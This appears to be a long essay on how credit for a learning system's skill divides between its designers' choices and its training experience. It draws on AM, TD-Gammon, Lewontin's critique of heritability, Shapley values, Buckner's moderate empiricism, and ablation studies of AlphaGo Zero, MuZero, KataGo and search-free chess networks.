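Similar disputes over credit long predate AlphaGo Zero. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a neural network that learned to produce the past tense of English verbs from examples, without an explicit rule for adding "-ed". Steven Pinker and Alan Prince criticized the work in 1988, as did Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever. Marcus cites both replies as vivid demonstrations that the format a designer chooses can strongly affect what a network learns.

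A network that learns the past tense of verbs works on numbers, so its designers have to decide how to turn "walk" into numbers. If they give each verb an arbitrary code, nothing the network learns about "walk" can help it with "talk", because the two codes have nothing in common. If the code describes the sounds in each word instead, similar verbs have similar codes, and patterns can carry over from one to another. Marking the verb's final sound as well makes the pronunciation of the regular ending especially easy to learn, since that sound determines whether the ending is pronounced as in "walked", "begged" or "wanted".

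A network with a helpful code still has to learn from examples which sounds go with which endings. But by choosing the code, the designer has made some patterns easy to find and others hard, and this contribution would not appear in a list of explicit rules. Training the same network on the same verbs with a different code would show how much the choice matters.

### AM and the Lisp language

AM, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1970s, explored mathematics by inventing concepts and looking for patterns in them. It was not a tabula rasa learner. Lenat explains in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that he gave it about a hundred incomplete concepts from elementary set theory, such as the union of two sets, and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. The program kept a list of possible tasks in order of priority, each with reasons for doing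 it. For example, it might try to generalize the idea of prime numbers because that idea had proved useful.

Within an hour, AM had rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also arrived at the theorem that every whole number above 1 factors into primes in just one way. Since Lenat had started it with sets, this seemed a remarkable amount of mathematics to get from a few hundred rules and concepts.

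Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, called the program's techniques "somewhat obscure" and used it to illustrate a wider problem in AI, where researchers built striking programs without stating clearly what theory the programs embodied. Without knowing exactly what a program's rules do, readers cannot tell how much of a discovery its author had already put into them.

Lenat (1983) identified another contribution that he had made without fully realizing it. AM represented its concepts as small programs in Lisp, a language built around lists and functions and closely tied to mathematics, and it created new concepts by altering old ones. Lenat concluded that AM had been fortunate, because small changes to these programs often produced something mathematically meaningful.

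For example, a Lisp program can test whether two lists are identical by comparing their first items, then doing the same with the rest of each list until both run out. Deleting the comparison of the items leaves a program that tests whether the lists have the same length, so one small change leads from identity to the idea of equal number. In a less suitable language, the same deletion might produce only an error.

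In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown drew similar conclusions from an attempt to extend the method. AM stalled because it could not find new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Making heuristics another subject for it to explore proved far harder than Lenat had expected. The difficulty helped show why AM had succeeded, and led Lenat and Brown to emphasize the "crucial and unique role of representation".

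This is reasonable evidence that Lisp mattered, since a similar method worked much less well on a different subject. But nobody ran a controlled experiment that tested AM with the same heuristics and a less suitable language, or with the same language and poorer heuristics. The computer scientist Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" for this reason in 1987, although he accepted that its behaviour was interesting and novel. The program chose its own path through the concepts, and Lenat had not written the factorization theorem in advance. How surprising that path was depends on how many of the available paths led somewhere interesting.

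### TD-Gammon

The best-documented of these disputes concerns backgammon, in which two players roll dice to race their pieces around a track. A piece alone on a point is called a blot, and the opponent can land on it and send it back to the start. Two or more pieces on a point are safe and block the opponent.

Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, describes a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, used temporal difference learning, a method that Sutton had developed. After each move, it compares the network's new estimate of White's chance of winning, P(t+1), with the previous estimate, P(t), and changes the weights by

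α × [P(t+1) − P(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇P(k)

The sum runs over all positions from k = 1 to t. Here ∇P(k) is the direction in which the weights must move to raise the estimate for position k, and α sets the size of the step. If White's estimated chance rises from 50% to 60%, the rule raises the estimates for earlier positions too. The number λ controls how far back the correction reaches. Tesauro set it at 0.7, so position t gets the full correction, the one before it 70% and the one before that 49%. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

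Tesauro called the approach "knowledge-free" because the input described only where the pieces were, not how to play well. But some of his choices helped the network learn. For each player and point, it received separate signals for one piece, two pieces and three pieces, with a fourth signal for any beyond three. A network can therefore learn that blots (single pieces) are bad and blocks (two or more together) are good by giving one signal a negative weight and another a positive weight. If the input had been a single number of pieces, learning this would have needed a more complicated calculation. Tesauro also tuned the size of the weight adjustments and chose a game whose random element suited the method.

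Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes networks that taught themselves backgammon, starting without strategic knowledge. To his surprise, the best of them reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. It played about as well as Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from expert games with the help of hand-made features. When he gave the self-taught networks those features as well, the resulting program, TD-Gammon, was much stronger. Later versions also looked two steps ahead, and version 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. TD-Gammon therefore had a good deal of human help in reaching near-champion level.

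TD-Gammon still learned things nobody had programmed into it. For 30 years, experts with certain opening rolls had almost always moved one piece to an exposed position, hoping to build a strong block there. The program rated moving one of its rearmost pieces higher. After a few leading players tried this and won tournaments, the old move practically disappeared from top-level play.

Pollack and Blair doubted that temporal difference learning deserved most of the credit for TD-Gammon's success. They first made their case in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* (1996) and gave a fuller account in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998). They kept nearly the same network and input but replaced the learning method with a much cruder one. They started with a champion network whose 3,980 weights were all zero, made a challenger by adding random changes to those weights, and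 had the two play a few games. If the challenger won enough of them, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way toward the challenger's. Then they repeated the process.

After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Pollack and Blair's best players won about 45%. The two researchers judged this similar to the performance of Tesauro's 1992 networks and concluded that his learning method had helped but was not essential.

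They gave most of the credit to self-play and to backgammon itself. A network that plays against itself always has an opponent about as good as it is. To test how much this helped, they trained other networks against fixed opponents of three different strengths, and all of these networks did worse than ones trained by a comparable form of self-play. They also found that while the two sides' pieces could still hit each other, each side's chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85%. Because a lucky roll can rescue a bad position, a weak player can nearly always still win or lose, and so can learn something from almost every move. In many other games, an early mistake settles the result, and a beginner learns very little from later moves.

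Pollack and Blair's own experiment also depended on tuning. They made it harder for challengers to win at two points in training, which they chose by watching the first run. With the same schedule, only one of ten further runs produced a competitive player. When they tied the changes to the challengers' success rate instead, all ten runs worked, though none produced a player quite as good as the original. They suggested that the first player had benefited from "extra inductive bias" because its schedule was tailor-made.

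Tesauro (1998) replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* by running his 1992 networks against Pubeval under the conditions Pollack and Blair had used. The network with the same number of internal units as theirs won 55.7% of 10,000 games, and a larger one won 60.2%. He estimated that the difference between 56% and 40–45% corresponded to 400 to 550 points in the backgammon rating system, which is about the gap between an average player and one of the best in the world.

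Tesauro also proposed an explanation. When he repeated their experiment, he reached 41%, and the weights were still very small when improvement stopped. With weights that small, a network does little more than add up its inputs, so it can learn that blots are bad but not that a certain point is valuable early in the game and a burden later. Pubeval also worked by simple addition, so a network able to combine its inputs in more complex ways should have been able to beat it. The cruder method apparently failed to find the complex combinations that temporal difference learning found.

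The comparison refutes the claim that the two methods reached similar levels, but much of Pollack and Blair's argument still holds. Even a very crude learner went from zero weights to winning two games in five against a decent program. Tesauro's observations help explain how. In 1995, he reported that his networks first learned the simple, additive part of backgammon, which alone was enough to play better than a typical human beginner. The input format made that part easy to learn, and the dice kept the games varied. Tesauro's learning method then found the more complicated strategies that the cruder method missed.

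Pollack and Blair recommended making this kind of test routine. Once a task and input format work well, researchers should try the weakest possible learning method on them to find out how much credit the better method deserves. In 1995, Tesauro expected a simple additive evaluation to be much less useful in chess and Go than in backgammon, because a piece's importance depends so heavily on the pieces around it. He also thought that games without dice would need some artificial source of randomness, or a program playing itself might keep exploring the same few lines. More than two decades later, AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it a deep convolutional network to evaluate whole positions and added random noise to its search.

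## The case that the question has no single answer as it stands

Defenders of AlphaGo Zero credit its skill mainly to the games it played, while Marcus credits much of it to the designers. Some philosophers and scientists would reject the question in this form, arguing that when two causes work together, there may be no fact about how much each contributed.

### Bricks, mortar and rectangles

The argument comes from biology, where people have long asked how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the geneticist Lewontin compares two ways for two men to build a wall. If both men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But when one man only prepares mortar for the other to build with, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks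 makes no sense. Lewontin thinks it is just as absurd to ask how many inches of a man's height come from his genes.

The psychologist Donald Hebb made the same point in a 1958 textbook, where he wrote that asking how much heredity contributes to intelligence is "like asking how much the width of a field contributes to its area" (quoted in Tredoux, 2019, *The Nature and Nurture of Rectangles*). A field 3 metres wide and 4 metres long has an area of 12 square metres, none of which can be attributed to the width alone.

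In AlphaGo Zero, the contributions of search and learning are hard to measure separately, because the search relies on the network's probabilities and evaluations, and the network learns from the results of the search.

Tredoux, who defends research on heritability, thinks the rectangle analogy confuses being essential with being important. If Hercules stands on a scale with a bee on his nose, both add to the reading, but Hercules adds more. Tredoux argues that the same holds for multiplication, because logarithms turn it into addition: log(3 × 4) = log 3 + log 4. Since log 4 is greater than log 3, the longer side contributes more to the area.

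The distinction is a good one, but the logarithms don't provide fixed shares. If a field is 3 metres by 4, the shorter side supplies 44% of the logarithm of the area when we measure in metres. If we measure the same field in units of 3 metres, the shorter side has length 1 and supplies none of it, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Even the ranking depends on what "contributes more" means. The longer side has the larger logarithm, but an extra metre on the shorter side adds 4 square metres, while an extra metre on the longer side adds only 3. A search and a network are even harder to compare because they have no common unit.

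### Many rectangles instead of one

Tredoux also replies by asking about a collection of rectangles. If they all have the same width, differences in height explain all the differences in area. A textbook illustration, Macmillan's *A geometric analogy to heritability*, shows such a group beside one in which the differences come from width. Heritability is this kind of measure. It is the proportion of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that is associated with genetic differences.

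We could do the same with game programs. If a laboratory trains one design for different lengths of time, the differences in strength will come almost entirely from experience, whereas if it trains many designs on the same number of games, the differences will come almost entirely from design. Both results would be correct, but each depends on which programs the laboratory chose to train.

This is Lewontin's main objection to the statistical method that geneticists use, the analysis of variance. It breaks down the difference between an individual's trait, Y, and the population average, m:

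Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e

G is the average for everyone with the same genes, and E is the average for everyone in the same environment. GE is the interaction, the part not explained by adding those two effects, and e covers random differences. G is averaged over whichever environments happen to be common, and E over whichever genes are, so a different population would give different results, even though the formula seems to separate the causes.

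Lewontin would rather study the norm of reaction, a table that gives the trait for every combination of genes and environment. He plotted one for fruit flies, using data on how well larvae with different chromosomes survived at three temperatures. Many of the lines crossed, so the better chromosome at one temperature was the worse one at another.

Learning systems could behave in the same way. Suppose design A reaches a rating of 1,000 after a short training run and 2,000 after a long one, while design B reaches 500 and 2,500. Each design averages 1,500, so an analysis that weighted short and long runs equally would find no overall effect of design, even though the designs differ by 500 points at each length. A laboratory that could only do short runs would conclude that A was the better design.

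Lewontin allows one exception. If the difference between two sets of genes is the same in every environment, the effects of genes and environment add up, and the analysis holds beyond the population studied. He sees little reason to expect this in general. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, notes wide agreement that neither genes nor environment deserves particular credit in a single case, and argues that the analysis of variance is a poor measure of causal strength even for populations.

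### Dividing the credit for an invented program

An example with invented ratings makes the difficulty easier to see. Imagine a Go program with two parts, a tree search and a trained network. Without the network, the search judges a position by playing random moves until the game ends. With neither part, the program moves at random, and we set its rating at 0.

Search alone raises the rating to 800, the network alone raises it to 1,600, and the two together raise it to 3,600. Search therefore adds 800 points if we add it first and 2,000 if we add it after the network. Its share of the credit for the same program is either 22% or 56%, depending on the order.

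The economist Lloyd Shapley devised a way to avoid choosing an order. It takes every order in which the parts could be added, records what each part brings when it arrives, and averages the results. For the search, this gives

½ × (800 − 0) + ½ × (3,600 − 1,600) = 1,400

The same calculation gives the network 2,200, and the two amounts add up to 3,600. Each part is credited with the points it adds on its own, plus half of the remaining 1,200, which appear only when both are present. Nothing in the program makes this equal split the true division, though it is a sensible convention for dividing money between business partners.

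The Shapley average also depends on what the program uses in place of a missing part. Suppose a program without a trained network judges positions by a simple hand-written rule instead of playing at random. Only the two versions without the network change.

| Invented ratings | Random play as the baseline | Hand-written rule as the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Neither search nor trained network | 0 | 1,000 |
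| Search only | 800 | 2,600 |
| Trained network only | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Both | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Shapley credit for search | 1,400 (39%) | 1,800 (69%) |
| Shapley credit for network | 2,200 (61%) | 800 (31%) |

Most of the credit goes to the network if the baseline is random play, but to the search if the baseline is the hand-written rule, even though the finished program is the same. Much of the dispute over AlphaGo Zero involves a similar choice of baseline. Silver and colleagues compared it with AlphaGo Master, which also used a search, so the comparison drew attention to human games and hand-made features. Marcus compared it with the Atari learner, which had no search, so the search looked like a large part of the difference.

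The credit also depends on how we list the parts. A tree search needs both a tree and a rule for choosing which branch to explore. Suppose each is useless without the other. If we count them as two parts instead of one, again using random play as the baseline, the search's total Shapley credit rises from 1,400 to 1,600, even though the program is the same.

Shapley's method is also hard to apply to real systems, because it needs a rating for every combination of parts. With six parts there are 64 combinations, and many of them are not working programs. Without the rules of Go there is no game to rate, and without a reward the network has nothing to learn from. Someone would have to decide what a program with no reward does, and that decision would affect every part's share.

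Even when the order in which parts are added makes no difference, that may be because of the scale used. Suppose a search always adds 400 Elo points and a network always adds another 400, so the two get equal credit on the Elo scale. A 400-point lead means odds of winning of 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead means odds of 100 to 1. Against an opponent who started out equal, each part therefore multiplies the odds by 10, so the part added first raises them from 1 to 10 and the part added second raises them from 10 to 100.

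A percentage for the designers' share has to come with a baseline, a list of parts and a scale, and people who choose these differently can give different percentages without being wrong about the program. This doesn't mean that the designers' choices and the games were equally important, or that we can't know anything about them.

### Moderate empiricism

Even an agreed percentage might not settle the philosophical dispute, because empiricists and nativists disagree mostly about what kind of structure a learner starts with. Hornstein urged Marcus to ask what kind of structure is innate instead of how much, and Buckner asks the same question from the empiricist side.

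Buckner defends what he calls origin empiricism, the view that the mind begins without ideas or concepts but may have powerful general faculties from the start, such as memory, imagination and attention. He argues that Locke and the Scottish philosopher David Hume held this view all along. Hume held that all our simple ideas first come from sense impressions, and he often relied on the imagination to explain what the mind then does with them. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this reliance "cheating". Buckner replies that Hume's principle restricts only where ideas come from and leaves him free to use any general faculty.

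Buckner revises the principle to make this explicit. In his version, the mind's simple concepts first come from "systematic, domain-general transformations of sensory impressions". A learner may have built-in ways of reworking its input if they are not designed for a particular subject, such as faces or biological categories. It can learn specialized methods later.

Buckner can accept most of Marcus's list of what AlphaGo Zero started with and still reject the conclusion. He objects that almost no empiricist has believed in a slate as blank as the one Marcus describes. He allows the tree search if it works equally well in many other domains. He finds it "more suspect" to adjust the size of the convolutional layers for Go, though he notes that designers have to choose some size and that the choice may not amount to innate knowledge in the traditional sense.

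The condition on the tree search is demanding. The search worked for three similar board games, but poker needed something different. Whether the search passes Buckner's test depends on how wide a range of domains he has in mind.

Buckner also thinks AI could let researchers test an old philosophical dispute by experiment. They could build some systems with abstract knowledge programmed in by hand and others with general abilities to learn such knowledge, then compare them on important tasks. He favors a network of several modules, each serving as one general faculty, but treats this as a hypothesis that could fail.

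### Does deep learning help the empiricist?

Childers, Hvorecký and Majer (2021), in *Empiricism in the foundations of cognition*, deny that deep learning supports empiricism. They were replying to a 2018 article in which Buckner argued that convolutional networks form general categories from their inputs much as empiricists say the mind does.

Childers and his co-authors use "prior" for anything fixed in a network before it starts to work, including its number of layers. In their view, the more priors a system needs, the less it deserves to be called empiricist. Buckner had accepted that a network might need "infinitely-strong, domain-general priors" to sort things reliably. An infinitely strong prior is a hard limit that data cannot overturn, such as the shared filters of a convolutional layer. Childers and his co-authors call adding such priors "a far cry from empiricism".

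They make two further arguments. One is that people sort and label the pictures an image classifier learns from, so the categories are already in the training set. This is close to Brooks's complaint about labelling, but it does not apply to self-play, where nobody labels the positions.

The other argument concerns adversarial attacks, which are small changes to a picture that people would hardly notice but that cause a network to misclassify it. Childers and colleagues conclude that networks sort pictures by features that people don't use, and so cannot show that human minds get their concepts from experience. That is a fair objection to using networks as models of the mind, but it has little bearing on where a network's own competence comes from. If a network relies on features that its designers never thought of, those features are more likely to have come from the data than from the designers.

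Their evidence also comes from image classifiers and game programs of the 2010s, so it cannot settle what later systems show. But the argument about priors doesn't depend on any particular network, and the two sides agree about nearly all the facts relevant to it. Buckner accepts that successful networks have a good deal of built-in structure, and Childers and colleagues accept that experience provides much of the content. Childers and colleagues focus on how much structure is built in, whereas Buckner asks whether that structure is specific to a subject. They could therefore agree on a complete list of AlphaGo Zero's parts and still disagree about whether to call it an empiricist machine.

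### Is convolution domain-general?

Buckner's position requires a way to distinguish domain-general from domain-specific structure. He suggests looking at the range of inputs a structure responds to. A tongue-darting mechanism that only flies can trigger is highly specific, while a memory that can store any experience is highly general. Most cases lie somewhere between, and Buckner acknowledges that the issue then becomes "how inputs should be counted".

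Whether convolution is a general or a specialized tool depends on how we count domains. It is general if we count by subject matter, since the same kind of layer helps with photographs and Go positions. But if we count by mathematical structure, both belong to a single domain of data in which the same local pattern can turn up in different places, and convolution is specialized for that domain.

Buckner would answer that convolution can help with any data that have the right mathematical pattern, even nonspatial data. But every bias helps with data that suit it. The rule against filling one's own eyes, for example, helps in every game that has eyes. If "domain-general" means only "useful wherever it is useful", the definition is circular and every bias satisfies it.

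A convolutional network's layout assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, as they are in ordinary photographs. Suppose the pixels in a large set of photographs were scrambled, with the same rearrangement applied to every picture. No information would be lost, because anyone who knew the rearrangement could undo it. A network that connects every unit to every pixel should learn as well as before, because nothing in its layout told it which pixels were neighbours. But a convolutional network would lose most of its advantage, because pixels that used to be neighbours would now be far apart and its assumption would be false.

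We can state that assumption without using the word "domain". If f is a convolutional layer and x is its input, then, ignoring the edges of the picture,

f(shifted x) = shifted f(x)

Moving a pattern in the input moves the layer's response by the same amount, a property mathematicians call equivariance. Buckner reproduces a list by Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio that describes other network designs in similar terms. Recurrent links, which feed a network's earlier states back into it, are equivariant to shifts in time. Attention, which lets a network weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others, is equivariant to changes in the order of the items.

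Once the assumption is stated separately, we can test how general it is. We choose a list of tasks in advance, for reasons unrelated to convolution, and count the tasks on which a learner does better with convolution than without it. This test is not circular, because convolution could fail on most of the tasks, but the result always depends on the list. Convolution might do well on a list of pictures and board games and badly on a list of tables of medical records, where the order of the columns has no meaning.

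Some comparisons of generality don't need a list. Leibniz and the French philosopher René Descartes thought that our innate ideas of space contain essentially all of Euclidean geometry. Buckner points out that convolution assumes much less about space and applies to many kinds of data that aren't spatial. We can reasonably call convolution more general than an innate geometry, even if nobody can say exactly how general it is.

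### Questions about a part that do have answers

Although nobody can divide the credit for a program's skill in a uniquely correct way, researchers can answer several narrower questions about each part.

Researchers can measure how much a program loses without one of its parts by ablation, which means removing or replacing the part and measuring the change. In the invented example, with random play as the baseline, removing the search lowers the program's rating by 2,000 points and removing the network lowers it by 2,800. These losses add up to 4,800, more than the program's whole rating of 3,600, so they can't be shares of that rating, though each still measures the effect of removing one part. The experimenter has to specify what replaces the missing part and whether the program trains again without it. Retraining makes a large difference in AlphaGo Zero because the search also produces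 the move probabilities from which the network learns, so switching off the search during a match is a different experiment from training without it.

We can also ask how much experience the part saves. Suppose a program with a certain built-in rule needs one million games to reach a given strength, and the same program without the rule needs five million. At that strength, the rule is worth four million games. Design and experience can be measured in the same unit here, unlike a search and a network. The figure may be different at another strength, since a hint that helps a beginner may be useless to an expert. If the program never reaches the target without the rule, no amount of that kind of experience can replace the rule.

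Researchers can also describe the part the designers supplied in a fixed language and measure the description's length. This shows how much the designers had to specify, but not how much difference that part made. A short description may also take an enormous amount of computation to turn into skill.

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed that measures of intelligence should discount the knowledge that designers build in. If two programs played a game equally well, but one had started with a table of good moves and the other had worked them out, the second would deserve a higher score. The proposal compares whole systems, so nobody has to divide the credit within a system. But it requires an estimate of how much each system was given, and two people who measure built-in knowledge differently may rank the systems differently. Chollet still wants learners to start with something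 built in. Buckner groups him with the moderate nativists, who ask for a few very general innate concepts, such as object, agent and number.

Finally, researchers can draw up a list of tasks in advance and count how many each part serves. Silver and colleagues used a simple version of this test for domain knowledge when they considered whether a part would have to change for another game. The rules of Go serve one game, the tree search served three, and gradient descent serves many tasks besides games.

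A part can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. The rules of Go are short and apply to only one game, yet AlphaGo Zero could not have played without them. The symmetry routine was also short and specific to Go, but AlphaZero learned Go without it.

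## What tests on board-game systems show about each supplied part

Silver and colleagues listed four items of domain knowledge for AlphaGo Zero: the rules of Go, the scoring convention, the grid-shaped input and the symmetries of the board. Researchers have since built strong programs that omit some of these items or need less of them. They have also tested parts that are not on the list, such as the search. In the best experiments, they changed a single part and retrained the program from random weights. In others, they changed several things at once or switched a part off only after training.

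### The rules of the game

AlphaGo Zero's search uses the rules to work out the board after each imagined move, to consider only legal moves, and to determine when an imagined game is over and who has won. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that does all three with a learned model.

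The model consists of three functions, which train together:

s⁰ = h(past boards)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, move k)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns the recent boards into a list of numbers, the hidden state s⁰. For each imagined move, g produces the next hidden state and predicts any immediate reward, r. The function f produces move probabilities and a position evaluation from any hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a board. The search therefore steps from one hidden state to the next without using the resulting boards. In training, the program runs g through five moves of a stored game. It adjusts all three functions so that their predictions match the search's move probabilities, the final result and the actual rewards, but it does not require hidden states to resemble boards.

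MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, although its network had 16 residual blocks to AlphaZero's 20. In Go, its learned model still worked well when the search ran for ten seconds a move, a hundred times longer than in training. The same method set a record on a standard benchmark of 57 Atari games.

MuZero planned at a superhuman level without a simulator, but it still relied on the rules of each game to learn. It trained by playing in an ordinary implementation of the game, which updated the board and determined the result. It also received a list of the legal moves before each search. It had no such list deeper in the search tree, but the network quickly learned not to predict moves that never occurred in its games. Its designers also chose the input format. They supplied the last eight boards for Go and shogi, but the last 100 for chess so that the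 program could predict draws correctly. A chess player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so 100 is a natural choice for someone who knows the rule. The search method and most of the network's layout came from AlphaZero.

Marcus predicted that one system for both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than a system for either alone. MuZero's designers did add general machinery, including the function g and a way of rescaling evaluations for games with unlimited scores. But they removed the simulator, AlphaZero's largest piece of game-specific knowledge. They also kept a few separate settings for the two kinds of game, such as 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari.

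### Scoring, and knowledge of Go that DeepMind left out

A self-taught program needs a score to learn from, so no experiment can remove scoring altogether. But designers can choose how much information the score provides. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, tested the effect of this choice with KataGo, an open-source program that also starts from random play and broadly follows AlphaZero's design.

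AlphaGo Zero learns only who won each game, while KataGo's network must also predict the final margin and who will own each point of the board. Wu explains the advantage with a game that a player loses by misjudging one region. The result alone doesn't identify which part of the position caused the loss, but the ownership of each point shows where the network's predictions were wrong. These extra targets contain no strategic advice, since they follow from Go's scoring rules, but a designer has to know that a Go result breaks down into points.

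KataGo also receives inputs that DeepMind deliberately left out of AlphaGo Zero. These inputs mark groups with one, two or three liberties (adjacent empty points, without which a group is captured), stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, and areas that are safe even if their owner stops replying. AlphaGo Zero had to learn all of this itself, and it learned ladders late in training.

To measure what each technique contributed, Wu removed one technique at a time and retrained the program from random weights for about two days. The table gives the loss in Elo after equal self-play computation, and how much more training the program needed to reach the same strength without that technique.

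| Part removed from KataGo | Elo lost | Extra training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | 190 | 1.65 times |
| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs and two small end-of-game rules | 161 | 1.55 times |
| Mixing long and short searches | 87 | 1.37 times |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Forced exploration, with its traces removed from the training targets | 53 | 1.25 times |

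These runs are unusually direct evidence of how much experience a supplied part can save. The Go-specific inputs saved about a third of the training, slightly less than global pooling, a general change to the network's layout. If the factors multiply, the inputs and scoring targets together made training about 2.6 times as efficient, and the four general techniques about 3.6 times. Wu suspects that the combined gain of roughly nine times is an underestimate, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the runs ended.

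In its full training run, KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero. The run took 1.4 GPU-years (a GPU-year is a year of computing on one graphics chip), while ELF OpenGo's took about 74. The ablation runs reached roughly the strength of a human professional, so they cannot show whether Go-specific inputs would raise a program's final strength or only help it get there sooner. AlphaZero succeeded without such inputs, which makes the second possibility more plausible.

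A Go network does not have to be trained for one exact set of rules or one board size. Wu varied the rules at random while training KataGo on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19, and a single network learned to handle them all. Marcus had pointed out that each trained version of AlphaZero could play on only one board, but KataGo's results suggest that this limit came from how DeepMind trained AlphaZero rather than from self-play.

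### The symmetries of the board

AlphaGo Zero used the symmetry of Go in both training and search. It added rotated and reflected copies of positions to its training data, and during search it rotated or reflected each position at random before the network evaluated it, so that errors tied to one orientation tended to average out. AlphaZero did neither and still won 61% of its games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, a lead of about 78 Elo points.

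Silver and colleagues reasonably conclude that the general method can recover the performance of one that exploits symmetry, but the match does not measure how much playing strength AlphaZero lost by giving up symmetry. AlphaZero also used more positions in each training step and always generated games with its newest network, without first testing it against the old one. Either difference could have made up for a loss. To isolate the effect of symmetry, DeepMind would have had to train AlphaZero on Go twice, with and without the symmetry routine, and keep everything else the same.

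### Search during play and during training

Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo Zero's network alone by having it play its most probable move without looking ahead. It rated 3,055 Elo, against 5,185 for the full program. The network alone was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten Fan Hui and rated 3,144 using a search that ran on 176 GPUs.

The 2,130-point difference measures only how much search adds to this finished network when the search has five seconds to run. It doesn't separate the contribution of search from that of learning, because the network learned by imitating the search, which also chose the moves in all 29 million training games.

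Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated these roles in MuZero. They trained versions that used the full search only to produce the network's training targets, or only to choose moves during training, and compared them with a version that looked just one step ahead. None of these versions searched when tested. The tests covered eight tasks, including Go on a 9 by 9 board, Atari games and simulated robots. On a scale where an untrained network scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%, the median results were:

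| How the program used the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Not at all (one step of lookahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Only to choose moves in training | 66.7% |
| Only to produce training targets | 68.5% |

Each use of search during training therefore added at least 20 points to the score of a player that did not search when tested. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that search is most useful for learning. They also found that the search rarely had to be deep, and that looking two steps ahead worked surprisingly well even in Go. Only one of the eight tasks was a board game, so the medians should not be applied directly to AlphaGo Zero. But they show why its 2,130-point gap does not measure everything search contributed.

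*When Search Teaches Style* (2025) criticizes the usual ablation of AlphaZero for changing the training and test conditions together, which mixes up their effects. It instead tests networks from different training conditions both with and without search.

The gap could also make search look more necessary than it is, because a program designed to learn without search might find another way to improve. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, built such a program, called KLENT. Its network estimates directly how good each move is, a number Q, where AlphaZero would use a search to find out. KLENT then computes improved move probabilities, π′, from the network's present ones, π:

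π′(move) ∝ π(move)^(β/(α+β)) × exp(Q(move)/(α+β))

The constant β keeps each change gradual, and α keeps the program from settling on one move too soon. With the experiments' values, α = 0.03 and β = 0.1, if two moves start out equally probable and one has a Q 0.1 higher, that move becomes about 2.2 times as likely as the other. The network then learns to reproduce π′, as AlphaGo Zero's network learned to reproduce the results of its search.

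On five smaller board games, KLENT reached an average win rate of 50% against fixed opponents after 75 million simulator evaluations, while the best search-based method needed 300 million. On a full-size Go board, KLENT learned about as efficiently as AlphaZero. With a search added afterwards, KLENT's network won an average of 77% of its games against a baseline program, compared with 32% for networks trained by AlphaZero's method and given the same amount of search.

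The number of simulator evaluations measures computation, however, not games played. Rivals that use search examine many imagined positions before each real move, so KLENT will have played many more games than they have for the same number of evaluations. Ota and colleagues also caution that they studied efficiency, and that search may still lead to stronger play when computation is plentiful. KLENT replaces tree search with another human invention, and the details of its design matter a great deal. Without the term that keeps its moves varied, its win rate in Animal Shogi, a miniature version of shogi, rose to 75% and then fell.

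### Chess without search

Chess networks can now play very well without looking ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to judge every legal move in a position. The network has 270 million weights and plays the move it rates highest. It earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It cannot have done this by memorizing positions, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

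But the transformer learned from a program that does search. Ruoss and his co-workers took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish evaluate each legal move for a twentieth of a second. This produced 15.3 billion examples and would have taken one processor more than 24 years. Stockfish's evaluations also came partly from human knowledge, because its evaluation network had learned from an older version that used hand-written chess heuristics. The transformer therefore learned from the results of both search and human heuristics, although neither was built into it.

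The chess system that Ruoss and colleagues trained on data from Stockfish was weaker than Stockfish itself. In a tournament among programs, it rated 2,299, compared with 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied the data. Because its input does not include earlier positions, Ruoss and colleagues added a check for moves that would cause a draw by repetition. The system also sometimes switched between several winning plans without finishing the game, so when its top five moves all appeared certain to win, they used Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them.

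The same tournament included the networks of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's approach. The ratings below can be compared with each other but not with the Go ratings above.

| How the program chooses a move | AlphaZero | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable move according to the network | 1,777 | 2,292 |
| Move leading to the best position evaluation | 1,992 | 2,418 |
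| Search with 400 simulations | 2,470 | 2,858 |

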